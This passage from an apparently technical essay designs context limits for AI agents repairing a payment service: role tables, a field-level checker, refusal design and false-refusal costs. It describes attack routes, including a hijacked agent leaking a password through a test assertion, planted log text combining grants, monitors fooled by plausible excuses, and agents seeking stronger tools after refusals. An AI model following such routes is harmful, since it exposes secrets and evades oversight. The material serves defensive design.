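The following month, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published a longer guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It lists measures that correspond closely to the parts of a context grant, including access policies for the organisation's information, filters on data streams, separate memories and strict retention periods. Iglesias adds in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that organisations must design and document their data flows, which the checker's records would help them do. The guide doesn't cover agents in organisations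 that process no personal data. A payment company has to process personal data, but synthetic fixtures can keep its repair agents away from most of it.

Sometimes a fault appears only with one customer's real record. The law doesn't forbid using that record, but the purpose limits which fields the agent can read. To reproduce a faulty refund, for example, the agent might need the currencies, the amounts and the number of instalments, but it wouldn't need the customer's name, email address or other purchases.

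### A policy for the payment repair

The payment team could divide the repair among four roles.

| Role | Receives | Can do | Does not receive | Can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Committed code, all tests, the database password | Run tests in a container | Repository logins | Failure records to the code fixer; test results to the reviewer |
| Log reader | One redacted log and one question | Answer the question | Source code, other logs | A file name, a line number and a failure type |
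| Code fixer | Failure records, source code, `tests/test_refunds.py` | Edit source code, request a test run | Logs, customer data, held-out tests | A proposed change |
| Reviewer | The change, failure records, test results | Comment, approve or reject | Logs, the code fixer's explanation | A verdict with reasons |

The test runner is ordinary software and needs no model. It looks up the password through a secret reference, so the password never has to enter a prompt. The other three components have separate contexts and share no memory. The log reader runs only when the failure records aren't enough, and its context ends after one answer. Reading the full log once costs $0.48 at Claude Fable 5.2's ordinary input price.

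The reviewer doesn't see the code fixer's explanation because a plausible excuse can keep it from noticing a bad change, as happened with some of the monitors in *ImpossibleBench*. Without the explanation, the reviewer may object to a change that has a good but unobvious reason. The harness could reveal the explanation after the reviewer gives a first verdict.

The code fixer still has one route to the password, because the test runner executes the code it writes on a machine that holds the password. A hijacked code fixer could make the refund function read the password and return it as the refund amount, which the failed assertion would then report. The test runner therefore has to filter values before it releases a record. In this case, requiring amounts to be numbers with two decimal places would block the password.

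### A justified request for more

Suppose the code fixer corrects `round_refund` and two of the three tests pass, but the third still returns 9.99. The failure record doesn't explain why. The service may have loaded an old rounding rule from a settings file, and the set-up section of the log would show which file it loaded. That section also contains the password. The code fixer sends this request:

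```
source:  run 2 log, set-up section
fields:  settings file, rounding mode
reason:  one refund test still returns 9.99
use:     diagnosis only
```

The harness adds the task and the name of the agent. The checker confirms that the repair is still running and that the team has listed both fields as safe to release. It also asks the test runner whether a refund test is still failing. It then extracts the two values, checks that the rounding mode is one of the few that exist, and returns about 20 tokens:

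```
settings file:  config/test.toml
rounding mode:  DOWN
```

The failing test counts as evidence because the checker can verify it independently. The reason helps people who decide unusual cases or read the record later, but it isn't evidence, because the model wrote it and planted text might have influenced it.

If the code fixer had asked for the entire set-up section, the checker would have refused. A useful refusal lists the fields the agent may request and makes clear that repeating the request won't work. If a refusal looks like a temporary error, the agent may look for a more powerful tool, as happened in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

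### Wrong refusals and the work of keeping a policy current

A checker that refuses legitimate requests can make an agent much less useful. Ji and colleagues compared their system, SEAgent, with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool behind its own model. IsolateGPT wrongly raised an alarm in up to 20% of tasks that used several tools, and task success fell by up to 34%. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, with few false alarms in most settings. Strict enforcement doesn't have to cause as much disruption as IsolateGPT did, though a benchmark's tools change less often than a company's code.

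Even a checker that rarely makes mistakes can interrupt many repairs. If it wrongly refuses 2% of necessary requests, and these errors are independent, a repair that needs ten requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A company that starts 1,000 repairs a day would see about 180 interrupted, and a person would have to handle those the agents couldn't work around. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so sending every refusal to a person would weaken the protection as well as slow the repairs.

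A team can measure whether the checker is too strict by counting repairs that failed because it withheld information they needed and could have had. Iyer and Babu call the equivalent figure for tools the over-block rate. The count of failed repairs is best reported alongside any count of blocked attacks, because a checker that refuses everything would score perfectly if only blocked attacks were counted.

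The policy also needs maintenance. If someone renames `payments/refunds.py`, a grant that lists the old name stops working. Granting access by module instead of by file avoids some of these failures but makes the grant slightly wider. The policy should be in version control, where people can review each change, but outside the folders that the code fixer can edit. Some organisations the ICO consulted favour starting with narrow access and widening it as an agent proves reliable. The checker's records can help with this because they show which fields agents request most often and which permitted fields they never use.

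Widening a policy one grant at a time is risky because two harmless grants can combine into a broad one. Suppose one grant lets the code fixer open any file that the log reader names, and another lets the log reader name any file on the machine. An attacker who can plant a line in the log could then get the code fixer to open the file that holds the database password. Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy languages that software can analyse, so a team can see what a new rule adds to the agent's overall access before adopting it.
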